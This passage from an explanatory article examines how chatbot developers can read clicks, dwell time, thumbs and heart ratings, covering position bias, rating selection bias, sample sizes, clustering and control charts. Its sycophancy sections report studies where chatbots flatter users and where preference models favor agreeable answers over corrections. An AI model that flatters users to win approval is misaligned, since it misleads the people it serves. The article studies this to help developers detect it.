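The method does need good estimates of how likely people are to look at each rank. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel get them from a small experiment that randomly moves lower results to the top and compares how often people click. If a page gets 40 clicks per 100 searches at rank 1 and 10 at rank 4, they estimate that people are a quarter as likely to look at rank 4 as at rank 1.

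*Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) describes a common formula that sets the examination probability to (1/rank)^η, where a higher η means stronger position bias. The table uses η = 1. With η = 0.5, half of searchers would look at rank 4, and D's 150 clicks would count as 300, the same as A's. A wrong guess about where people look can therefore change which page seems best.

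The correction has other limits:

- It can't help a page that nobody sees, because zero clicks stay zero whatever the weight.
- The simplest version assumes that people click only relevant pages. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, call this unrealistic, and the Cornell students who clicked the worse of two results they had probably seen are a good example.
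- Real logs are messy. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) found that the examination probabilities that standard methods learned from a search engine's clicks didn't fall with rank, perhaps because the data included invalid and malicious clicks. It used the share of clicks at each position instead, which is cruder because better pages tend to sit higher.

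Even so, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel report that their method substantially improved results on a working search engine.

Chatbot developers can apply this lesson by asking how many users saw a problem they could have complained about. Suppose an old version makes a certain error in the first paragraph, which everyone reads, and a new version makes it in the last paragraph, which only half of users reach. Complaints about the error could halve even though it is just as common. Developers can partly check for this by recording whether the end of an answer appeared on the screen.

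### Dwell time and satisfied clicks

A click shows that a result looked promising, but the page may be useless. Search engines therefore also measure dwell time, which is how long the person stays on the page before returning to the results. They can then count a click as satisfied only if the person stays long enough, say 30 seconds, or doesn't return at all.

Fox and colleagues tested whether such behavior goes along with the satisfaction people report. According to Joachims and colleagues (2007), they found that the length of a search session and the number of results pages a person saw indicated satisfaction with the session. For individual results, a combination of measures including reading time and how the person left the results page predicted relevance well.

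Reading time is less reliable by itself. The 2007 article also cites research by Kelly and Belkin (2004), who found that reading time didn't indicate relevance in search because it varied so much between people and tasks. Someone checking tomorrow's weather may be satisfied after five seconds, while someone reading a badly written tax guide may spend ten minutes and learn nothing.

Dwell time is even harder to use for chatbots because an update changes the text itself and can change its length, whereas reordering search results leaves the pages the same length. When OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, its average HealthBench answer became about 12% shorter. People reading at the same speed would have spent about 12% less time on those answers, whether they were better or worse. A complaint soon after an answer is better evidence, much like a searcher's quick return to the results page.

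### Good abandonment

Search companies also used to treat abandonment, meaning a search with no clicks, as a sign of failure. But by 2008, results pages often contained the answer, such as a weather forecast or an exchange rate, so people didn't need to click. Li, Huffman and Tokuda tried to estimate how often this happened at Google in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009).

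They sampled 3,600 abandoned queries from three countries. Each had led to no click and no further query within 24 hours. They couldn't ask the searchers what they had wanted, so they judged from each query whether an ideal results page could have answered it. "1 USD in GBP" counted, while "free ringtones" didn't, because the searcher presumably wanted to download something. The table shows the share of abandoned queries that a results page could have answered, including the doubtful cases.

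| Country | Mobile | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper bounds, since Google's page didn't always contain the answer. Li and colleagues checked the pages and judged that Google had clearly or possibly answered 70% of these queries on mobile and 56% on PC.

Their judgments could also be wrong about individual searchers. One of them was watching a basketball game and searched on his phone for "iupui", the name of one of the teams. He saw the university's full name on the results page and put the phone away. By their rules, they would have classed this as a query that a results page couldn't satisfy.

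So an improvement to a search engine can reduce clicks and increase abandonment. This is even more true of chatbots, which almost always try to give the whole answer immediately. Developers can still use Li and colleagues' method of deciding from the request alone whether one answer could be enough, and only then looking at what people did. A developer would expect a user to leave after asking for a currency conversion, but if many more users start leaving after the first step of a long debugging session, something may have gone wrong. An overall abandonment rate combines both cases, so a developer comparing versions should look at each kind of request separately.

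### The Bing bug that raised queries and revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. Both were among the main things Bing's executives wanted to increase in the long run, so the bug looked like a great success by the company's own goals.

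People had to search again because the results were bad, and they clicked on the ads more because the ads looked better by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop raising its prices, which can bring in more money at first but drives customers to competitors over time.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

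A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test, the company decides how many users each version gets, so the number of users can't show which version is better. Queries per session should generally go down if people still finish what they came to do, because a good search engine answers quickly. But a drop can also mean that people gave up. Sessions per user should go up, because satisfied people come back more often. So Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of Bing's overall measure of success, and they advise against using revenue per user without other constraints.

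In an invented example, a typical user visits 10 times a month and makes 2 queries each time, 20 in total. A bug raises the number of queries per visit to 2.2, so the total rises 10% to 22. If the user gets annoyed and cuts back to 9 visits, the total falls to 19.8, slightly less than before the bug. An experiment that ended before the user changed their habits would have recorded only the increase.

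Sessions per user hardly changes in most experiments. In the slides *seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters*, Kohavi models the changes in this metric across Bing's experiments as a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A reported gain of 2% would be eight standard deviations from the mean, and Kohavi advises looking for a mistake before celebrating. The metric is hard to inflate by accident, but many real changes in quality will be too small to show up in it.

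A developer can split chatbot messages in the same way:

messages per user = conversations per user × messages per conversation

In another invented example, an update raises messages per conversation from 4 to 5 but reduces conversations per user from 10 to 9 a month. Messages per user rise 12.5%, from 40 to 45, even though people use the chatbot 10% less often. A developer who saw only messages per user might ship the update.

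A developer would still need to find out whether people are getting things done, and has to be careful about what counts as a conversation, because some people open a new chat for every question and others keep one going for months. Using periods of inactivity to separate conversations, as Bing did with search sessions, would treat these people more equally.

### Where the search models don't fit

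A search results page usually has about ten options, and a person who clicks one has usually seen some of the others. A chatbot gives one answer, so if the user accepts it, the developer learns nothing about the other answers the model could have given. The correction for position bias doesn't transfer easily either. A search engine can show the same page at rank 1 and rank 4 and compare the clicks, but a chatbot usually writes a new answer each time, so the developer can't separate an answer's quality from the effect of its position by moving it around.

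Long conversations cause another problem. In the examination model, a click depends on one results page, but in a chat, a user's reaction to the tenth answer also depends on the previous nine. The user may be tired of correcting the chatbot or may have settled for less than they wanted. If the tenth message complains about a mistake in the third answer, a developer who blames the most recent answer would penalize the wrong one.

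The biggest difference from web search is that a chatbot can flatter its users. In the examination model, a page's relevance is fixed before the search engine ranks it. A higher rank may get the page more clicks, but it doesn't rewrite the page to suit the reader. A chatbot writes its answer for one person and can make the same bad advice more or less pleasing.

Search has a milder version of this problem, because a link's description can make a page seem better than it is. But people find out when they open the page, and they can go back and choose another. The 2005 study tested the assumption that a result clicked later was better than one clicked earlier. This matched the judges' views of the descriptions 46.9% of the time and their views of the actual pages 64.3% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but Joachims and colleagues think it plausible that people were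 correcting for misleading descriptions.

If a chatbot tells someone that their weak business plan is excellent, they can't click through to find out that it isn't. They may learn this months later, when a bank turns them down or their shop has no customers, and the chatbot's telemetry won't connect that to the conversation. Sessions per user is a useful measure for search because bad results annoy people, who then visit less often. It wouldn't necessarily work for a chatbot, because flattery can please people and may bring them back more often.

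## Who rates answers, and do they rate flattering ones higher?

Ratings are rare on every product with published figures. Google's engineers rated about 0.6% of their coding assistant's messages, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Ratings this sparse can mislead a developer because the users and conversations behind them may be unusual, and because raters may reward an answer for something other than its quality, such as agreeing with them. Getting every user to rate every answer would remove only the first bias.

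### How uneven rating distorts the thumbs-up share

Suppose that a share s of answers satisfy the people who asked for them. Satisfied users press thumbs-up on a fraction r1 of those answers, and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down on a fraction r0 of theirs. Out of N answers, N × s × r1 get a thumbs-up and N × (1 − s) × r0 get a thumbs-down. Dividing the thumbs-up by all the ratings cancels N:

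thumbs-up share = s × r1 ÷ (s × r1 + (1 − s) × r0)

If r1 and r0 are equal, the thumbs-up share equals s. But an annoyed person may have more reason to click than a satisfied one. The table uses invented figures for 100,000 answers.

| Situation | s | r1 | r0 | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 0.5% | 2% | 450 | 200 | 69% |
| Answers get worse | 80% | 0.5% | 2% | 400 | 400 | 50% |
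| Answers get worse, and satisfied users rate twice as often | 80% | 1% | 2% | 800 | 400 | 67% |
| Answers get worse, and dissatisfied users rate half as often | 80% | 0.5% | 1% | 400 | 200 | 67% |

Before the update, 90% of answers satisfy people, but only 69% of ratings are thumbs-up because dissatisfied users are four times as likely to rate. When satisfaction falls by 10 points, the thumbs-up share falls by 19. If a new layout also makes satisfied users twice as likely to rate, the share is 67%, which hides almost all of the drop. A developer could still notice in the raw counts that thumbs-down had doubled. If dissatisfied users instead become half as likely to rate, perhaps because they doubt that anyone reads the ratings, the number of thumbs-down doesn't change, and the only sign of the drop is a loss of 50 thumbs-up.

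The formula is easier to use as a ratio:

thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × [r1 ÷ r0]

Before the update, satisfying answers outnumber the others 9 to 1, but thumbs-up outnumber thumbs-down only 2.25 to 1, because r1 ÷ r0 is a quarter. When the answers get worse, the true ratio falls to 4 and the observed ratio to 1, so both fall by the same factor. A developer who doesn't know r1 or r0 can therefore still compare two versions, as long as r1 ÷ r0 stays the same. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) relies on a similar assumption. It warns that people who rate Claude's answers are a self-selected group whose rates shouldn't be compared with those of general traffic, but it treats trends within the ratings as informative.

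An A/B test controls for layout changes, since both groups see the same buttons. But r1 ÷ r0 can still differ between the groups, because the answers themselves can affect how willing people are to rate. If the new version is more effusive, users who enjoy that may rate more often, while those who find it tiresome may leave without rating. The thumbs-up share could then rise even though fewer people are satisfied.

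### Who gives feedback and who doesn't

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They recruited people through AI forums, their own social media accounts and a paid survey site, where they screened for chatbot use and feedback. Because of this recruitment, the 84% of respondents who had given feedback can't be used to estimate how common rating is. The survey is more useful for comparing respondents. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to have written a comment. Differences between demographic groups were mostly small, though over three quarters of the sample were under 35 and 63% were men.

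If daily users rate answers more often than occasional users today, thumbs data will overrepresent people who already know how to get good answers from a chatbot. An update that confused occasional users might then hardly affect the ratings.

Some people don't rate answers because they don't know they can. About a third of the 78 respondents who hadn't used ChatGPT's feedback features gave this reason, more than gave any other. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, five of whom had little experience using chatbots for complex tasks. These five, who included teachers and retired people, gave up on tasks especially often, and either hadn't known they could give feedback or said that ChatGPT had never asked for it.

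The experienced users had other reasons for not rating answers. Some found it hard to explain what was wrong, or thought it quicker to fix the answer themselves. Others started a new chat or tried a different company's model. One stopped giving feedback once the chatbot had got basic things wrong more than twice. All of them were dissatisfied and left no rating, so r0 may be lower than you would expect if you assume that angry users click thumbs-down.

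Product design also affects who rates. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* examined 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback on those features. The others almost always asked for negative feedback but much less often for positive feedback. Some asked for both on the web but only for negative feedback on a phone, so their thumbs-up share could fall just because more people were using phones.

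When the same researchers tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, people readily used the thumbs to rate an unhelpful answer. Some who were asked to imagine a harmful answer instead looked for a way to report it, because they saw the thumbs as a vote. A company that counts only thumbs may therefore miss some of the most serious complaints.

Some kinds of conversation also attract more ratings than others. Han and colleagues found that hearts on Meta's chatbot clustered in personal writing, recommendations and what they call AI bonding, and that people often used them to end a conversation warmly. So an update that made the chatbot worse at tax questions would probably have little effect on how often people give hearts.

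### What raters rewarded in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the second bias in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted this model:

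P(answer A preferred) = σ(α1 × φ1 + α2 × φ2 + … + α23 × φ23)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 if neither does. Each α is the weight of that feature in people's choices, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a far larger preference model (a reward model trained on people's choices) that learned from the same data.

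With everything else equal, a single feature of an answer changed the chance that people preferred it by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. People also favored truthful answers, and it's unclear which they would prefer when truth and agreement conflict.

To test this, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as "the sun is yellow when viewed from space", and had a model write answers that agreed with each one and answers that corrected it. To make the agreeing answers as persuasive as they could, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Without looking anything up, five paid workers then compared each agreeing answer with a correction that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but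 less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers expected the workers to judge more reliably because they weren't the people who held the mistaken belief, so actual users might do worse.

The preference model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human choices, made the same comparison. For the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the agreeing answer to the explained correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it preferred the agreeing answer 95% of the time when the correction was only a line such as "I don't think that's right". The second comparison was uneven because it matched one sentence against the best of thousands of paragraphs. Still, the difference suggests that a correction needs an explanation to score well.

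### Agreement that people should and shouldn't reward

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery, so a preference for agreeable answers may be harmless. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate flattery from agreement with valid claims. An AI grader labeled whether each user's claim was valid and scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). In an earlier check, the grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 items.

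They applied it to HH-RLHF and two other collections. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website, who ask their own questions and compare two models' answers. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries, gathered to study differences in values. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

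| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreeable answers is small, partly because the two answers were often equally agreeable (51.8% of the time in Chatbot Arena). Where they differed, people chose the more agreeable one in about 59% of cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

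That is a fair reading of the averages, but Chatbot Arena is the collection most like a chatbot company's side-by-side tests, because its voters judge answers to their own questions. There, the preference for agreement was strongest when the user's moral claim was invalid, and it was about twice as large when the stakes were high (16.3 points) as when they were low (7.8). The comparison isn't adjusted for other differences between the answers, which on Chatbot Arena usually come from two different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better written. Even so, the result is a reason for caution in relying on users' votes about personal disputes.

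### Warmth, bluntness and length

Experiments that vary a chatbot's manner show more clearly what people respond to. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday topics with an ordinary chatbot, an "objective" one or one of two sycophantic ones, and rated it on five-point scales. The objective chatbot got the lowest ratings, averaging 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version.

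If these results apply to real products, developers may struggle to catch sycophancy with ratings. An update that made an ordinary chatbot much more flattering might leave satisfaction about the same, while one that made it more objective would look like a regression.

People given a direct choice tended to pick the flattering chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In the advice experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants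 also trusted the sycophantic model more.

Users can give a thumbs-up because they felt understood or because they got good advice, so a company that wants to know whether the advice was good has to ask about it separately.

Warmth can also make people less critical. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using chatbots to look for information, participants agreed more with wrong answers from a warm chatbot than with those from a less warm one. The study measured agreement, not ratings, but someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to give it a thumbs-down for being wrong.

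There is less evidence on length, and it is mixed. The one-line corrections in the 2023 experiment did very badly, but verbosity was the most common fault in the answers that users of the Chinese assistant in UXBench disliked. People may dislike extra words except when a chatbot contradicts them and they want an explanation.

### Why a correct refusal or correction gets a thumbs-down

Users may rate a refusal poorly even when it was right, because they didn't get what they asked for and may never find out whether it kept them from harm. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict users' heart reactions, and it sometimes gave valid refusals low scores because users rarely react well to them. Filtering such cases out of the training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally.

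Corrections pose a different problem because people judge an answer by what they already believe. For example, a tenant might be sure that her landlord must give 60 days' notice. If the chatbot correctly tells her it's 30, that will look like a factual error to her, and she'll be rating honestly when she gives it a thumbs-down. If the chatbot agrees with her instead, she might just as honestly give it a thumbs-up and discover the mistake a month later.

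The effect on an overall rating may be tiny, because refusals were rare in the public chat logs that Liu and colleagues sampled. But a developer who broke the ratings down by topic could find that the most cautious version scored worst on the requests where caution mattered.

### When people rate disagreement well

People don't always prefer to hear that they're right. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or gave a balanced account. The balanced chatbot had the highest average trust score (5.49), followed by the reinforcing one (5.17) and the opposing one (4.56). The opposing chatbot's score was significantly lower than the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Three participants found the opposing chatbot pushy or rigid, but another distrusted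 it because it adopted her opinion after she questioned it once.

Some people also want to be challenged. In the experiment with three chatbots, 45.4% of people did not choose the sycophantic one, and those who chose the challenging one were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say that it gave the most objective advice.

The results may also depend on whom a company asks and how. In Community Alignment, people marked down answers by 7.7 points when the answers endorsed unsupported claims users had made about themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these participants may have judged answers with values in mind, while Chatbot Arena's voters may simply have picked the answer they liked.

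People can usually tell when a chatbot is flattering them. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic as far more sycophantic than the others, a difference of 2.3 standard deviations. The scale measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Trust and intention to use the chatbot were lower with some of these and higher with others. An update could therefore make a chatbot both more irritating and more appealing, and its average rating might barely change.

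Half of the 16 people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* complained that chatbots agreed with them too readily. One said ChatGPT "just tells me what I want to hear, and that makes me uncomfortable", and three others felt the same. All four were among the five inexperienced users who hadn't known they could give feedback or had never been asked for it. This is a very small group, but they probably never reported their discomfort to OpenAI with a thumbs-down.

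## How large must a quality drop be before sparse feedback shows it?

Even if every rating were accurate, a developer would need a great many to notice a small drop in quality. The number of ratings varies by chance from one batch of answers to the next, even when the chatbot has not changed.

Meta reports heart reactions on 0.1% of messages. At that rate, 100,000 answers should get about 100 hearts. For a rare event, the standard deviation of the count (its typical distance from the average) is roughly the square root of the expected count, so here it is 10. About a third of the time, the count will be below 90 or above 110. If an update made people 10% less likely to give a heart, the expected count would fall to 90, and the developer couldn't tell that drop from chance variation.

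With 10 million answers, the expected number of hearts is 10,000 and the standard deviation is 100, or 1% of the total. A 10% drop would mean 1,000 fewer hearts, which is ten standard deviations and far too large to be chance.

### How many answers a test needs

A developer planning an A/B test can work out in advance how many answers each version must give. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, describe a widely used rule of thumb. For a signal that an answer either gets or doesn't get, such as a thumbs-down, the rule is:

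n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

- n is the number of answers needed in each arm, meaning each of the two groups in the test.
- p is the share of answers that get the signal under the old version.
- d is the smallest difference in that share that the developer wants to detect.

The 16 in the rule comes from testing at the 5% level with 80% power. At the 5% level, a test of two equally good versions will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. With 80% power, a test will miss a true difference of size d one time in five. The gap between two observed rates has a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) of √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n), and it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. For 80% of tests to reach that threshold, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting d to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives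 a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², about 15.7, which the rule rounds to 16.

For hearts, p is 0.001. A 10% relative change moves the rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, so d is 0.0001:

n = 16 × 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 1.6 million answers per arm

The table gives the same calculation for other signals and changes.

| Share of answers with the signal | 5% relative change | 10% relative change | 20% relative change |
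|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.4 million | 1.6 million | 400,000 |
| 1% | 630,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| 10% | 58,000 | 14,000 | 3,600 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many answers. When ratings are rare, detecting a 10% change in how often people rate takes about 1,600 ratings in each group being compared, regardless of how many answers it takes to collect them. The Google engineers whose logs Nam and colleagues studied rated about 200 answers in nine weeks. If Google had split those users into two equal groups, each would have had about 100 ratings, enough to detect a change of about 40%.

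The developer has to choose d. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) suggests basing it on results from previous experiments or, failing that, on the smallest effect that would matter in practice. A test that is too small can easily show no significant drop even when quality has fallen. With 160,000 answers per arm, a tenth of what the heart example needs, a real 10% drop would produce a significant result only about one time in seven.

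### Faults that affect a small share of requests

Suppose that users give a thumbs-down to 1% of answers. If an update makes every kind of answer a little worse and the rate rises by a tenth, to 1.1%, a test needs about 160,000 answers per arm to detect it. But an update may break only one thing, such as answers about one country's taxes. If those make up 1% of requests and their thumbs-down rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the overall rate becomes:

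0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 2% = 1.01%

The rate of negative ratings doubles among people asking about taxes, but the overall rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points. The difference to detect, d, is now 0.0001 instead of 0.001, so the test needs 100 times as many answers, about 16 million per arm.

A test that covers only the tax questions has to detect a change from 1% to 2%. Because these rates are far apart, it's better to use their average, 1.5%, for p, which gives about 2,400 answers per arm. Only one request in 100 is about taxes, so the developer has to collect about 240,000 answers of all kinds per arm to get them, which is still far fewer than 16 million.

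People who run online experiments call this triggered analysis, because it counts only the users or requests that the change could affect. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) shows that including unaffected users always increases variance and, for many metrics, also dilutes the effect. The developer can get the overall effect by multiplying the effect inside the slice by the slice's share of traffic, as *Zero to Hero* (2021) explains. In the tax example, a rise of 1 percentage point in 1% of requests is a rise of 0.01 percentage points overall.

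Limiting the analysis to cases affected by a change works well for a new button that only some people see. It's harder for a model update, which can change the wording of nearly every answer. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) points out that finding every case where the old and new outputs differ takes a lot of resources, and suggests that checking a sample can be enough, since the resulting bias shrinks as the sample grows. A chatbot developer would also need to decide which differences count, since two tax answers can give the same advice in different words.

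The slices should depend only on things the update can't change, such as the topic of a user's first message. If a developer looked only at conversations longer than five messages, and the new version made conversations longer, the old-version and new-version groups would contain different kinds of people.

Checking many slices also produces false alarms. With 100 slices and no real change, about five will show a significant difference at the 5% level. The developer can lower the level to 0.05% for each slice, which raises the number of answers needed in the tax slice from about 2,400 to 5,500 per arm. But a fault will still go unnoticed if nobody thought to check its slice, or if the slice gets only a few hundred requests during the test.

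### Many ratings from one user

The rule assumes that each answer is independent of the others, but a single user gets many answers. Some people never rate anything and others do it all the time, so ten answers to one person give a developer less information than ten answers to ten people. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for the simplest case, where every user gets the same number of answers. The variance of the average rises by this factor:

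1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per user, and ρ (rho) is the within-user correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between users. If ρ is 0, a user's reactions to different answers are independent and no adjustment is needed. If ρ is 1, a user reacts the same way to every answer, so ten answers give no more information than one.

In Meta's published test of a chatbot trained to attract hearts, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions but calculated statistical significance as if each prompt were independent. With one million prompts per arm, a moderately trained version got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline. The p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the versions were the same, was 0.034. Even on that assumption, the estimate is imprecise, since their 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to about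 19% more hearts.

If each user sent 10 prompts and the within-user correlation was 0.05, the variance would be 45% higher, since 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The p-value would rise to about 0.08, no longer significant at the 5% level. The 10 prompts and the 0.05 correlation are both assumptions, but the correlation isn't extreme. It's about what you'd get if one user in 50 gave a heart to 5% of answers and everyone else never gave any.

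Uneven use makes the problem worse. If nine of every ten users sent one prompt each and the tenth sent 91, the average would still be 10, but the variance would be about five times as large as with independent prompts. The table shows the results under each assumption for Meta's moderate version and for a more heavily trained one, which got 28% more hearts.

| Assumption | Variance | p-value for the 9.7% rise | p-value for the 28% rise |
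|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | × 1 | 0.034 | 0.000000004 |
| 10 prompts from every user, correlation 0.05 | × 1.45 | 0.08 | 0.000001 |
| 1 prompt from most users, 91 from a tenth of them, correlation 0.05 | × 5.1 | 0.35 | 0.009 |

The larger rise holds up in every row, so clustering is no reason to doubt that training on hearts can produce more of them. The smaller rise is about the size of change a developer would hope to catch in an ordinary update, and whether it holds up depends on the assumption about clustering.

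Deng, Knoblich and Lu consider it unrealistic to assume that every user has the same number of answers, and recommend the delta method instead. The developer adds up each user's ratings and answers, then calculates the variance from how those totals differ between users. *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* (Deng, Lu and Qin, 2021) shows that this gives the same result as the standard correction in economics.

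Developers also need to allow for clustering when they plan a test. Zhou and colleagues at Apple found that an experiment on 10% of daily traffic would need to run for one week according to the ordinary formula, but four weeks according to the formula corrected for clustering. In their simulations, tests designed with the ordinary formula had only 68% to 76% power instead of the intended 80%.

Sometimes the clusters are whole companies. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) notes that everyone under the same business contract must have access to the same features, so a developer has to randomize by contract. A million prompts from 200 companies may provide less evidence than far fewer prompts from unrelated people.

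A developer must also decide whether to average over answers or over users. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) warns that the two averages can lead to contradictory conclusions. For example, if an update annoyed people who send 100 messages a day and pleased people who send one a week, thumbs-down per answer could rise while the average user's thumbs-down rate fell.

### Comparing before and after

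Without an A/B test, a developer has to compare this week's feedback with feedback from earlier weeks, when people may have been asking for different things.

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. Programming was a more common topic than games on weekdays but a less common one at weekends. Questions about religion and philosophy became more common late at night, and conversations about relationships surged on Valentine's Day. Language learning and science became less common in the summer. Programming was much less common in September than in January, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues think was partly because users who were less technical had joined.

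They didn't measure ratings, but changes like these could easily affect ratings. On Meta's chatbot, hearts are more common in emotional conversations, so a surge of questions about relationships would probably bring more hearts even without an update.

A change in how much each group of users chats can have a similar effect. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), programming made up 5.1% of conversations among the least active Bing Copilot users and 8.9% among the most active, while travel made up 3.2% and 1.2%. If light users stop coming after a holiday season, the mix of tasks will shift toward programming.

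A large sample can show that ratings fell without showing that answers got worse. *Who's in Charge?* reports that 75.7% of user ratings of Anthropic's Claude were thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, with 42,857 ratings in each month. That is a drop of nearly eight standard errors if the ratings are independent, and it would still be significant if clustering made the variance five times as large. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the ratings could have fallen because the answers got worse, because different people were rating, or because the same people were asking for harder things.

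Suppose that the thumbs-down rate is 1% and the chatbot gives a million answers a day. Chance alone would move the daily rate by about 0.01 percentage points. If changes in users and tasks move it by another 0.05 points, the standard deviation of the daily rate is:

√(0.01² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.051 points

With 100 million answers a day, chance would contribute only 0.001 points, but the total would still be 0.05, so beyond a certain volume, more traffic hardly improves a before-and-after comparison.

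### Alarm thresholds

A developer can monitor a chatbot with control charts, which factories have long used to tell real faults from ordinary variation. In a basic chart, the developer calculates the average and standard deviation of a metric over a normal period, then investigates any day when the metric is more than three standard deviations from that average. This happens by chance about once in 370 days.

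This works for big jumps but is slow to reveal small, lasting changes, because each day looks nearly normal by itself. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the small deviations. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the formula. To look for a rise, the developer calculates each day:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + y − k)

Here y is the day's deviation from the average, in standard deviations. The allowance k is half the shift the developer wants to catch quickly, so it's 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. On normal days the total moves back toward zero, while a lasting rise increases it until it passes a threshold, h, often set at 5. A second total detects falls.

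In an invented example, an update raises the thumbs-down rate by about one standard deviation:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation (y) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Running total | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

No day comes close to three standard deviations, so the basic chart gives no alarm. The running total passes 5 on day 9.

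The next table uses the chapter's average times to an alarm, treating each observation as one day. The thumbs-down rates assume a usual rate of 1% and a daily standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, as in the earlier example.

| Thumbs-down rate after the update | Shift in standard deviations | Days to an alarm, basic chart | Days to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% (no change) | 0 | 370 | 465 |
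| 1.025% | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1.05% | 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 1.10% | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 1.15% | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

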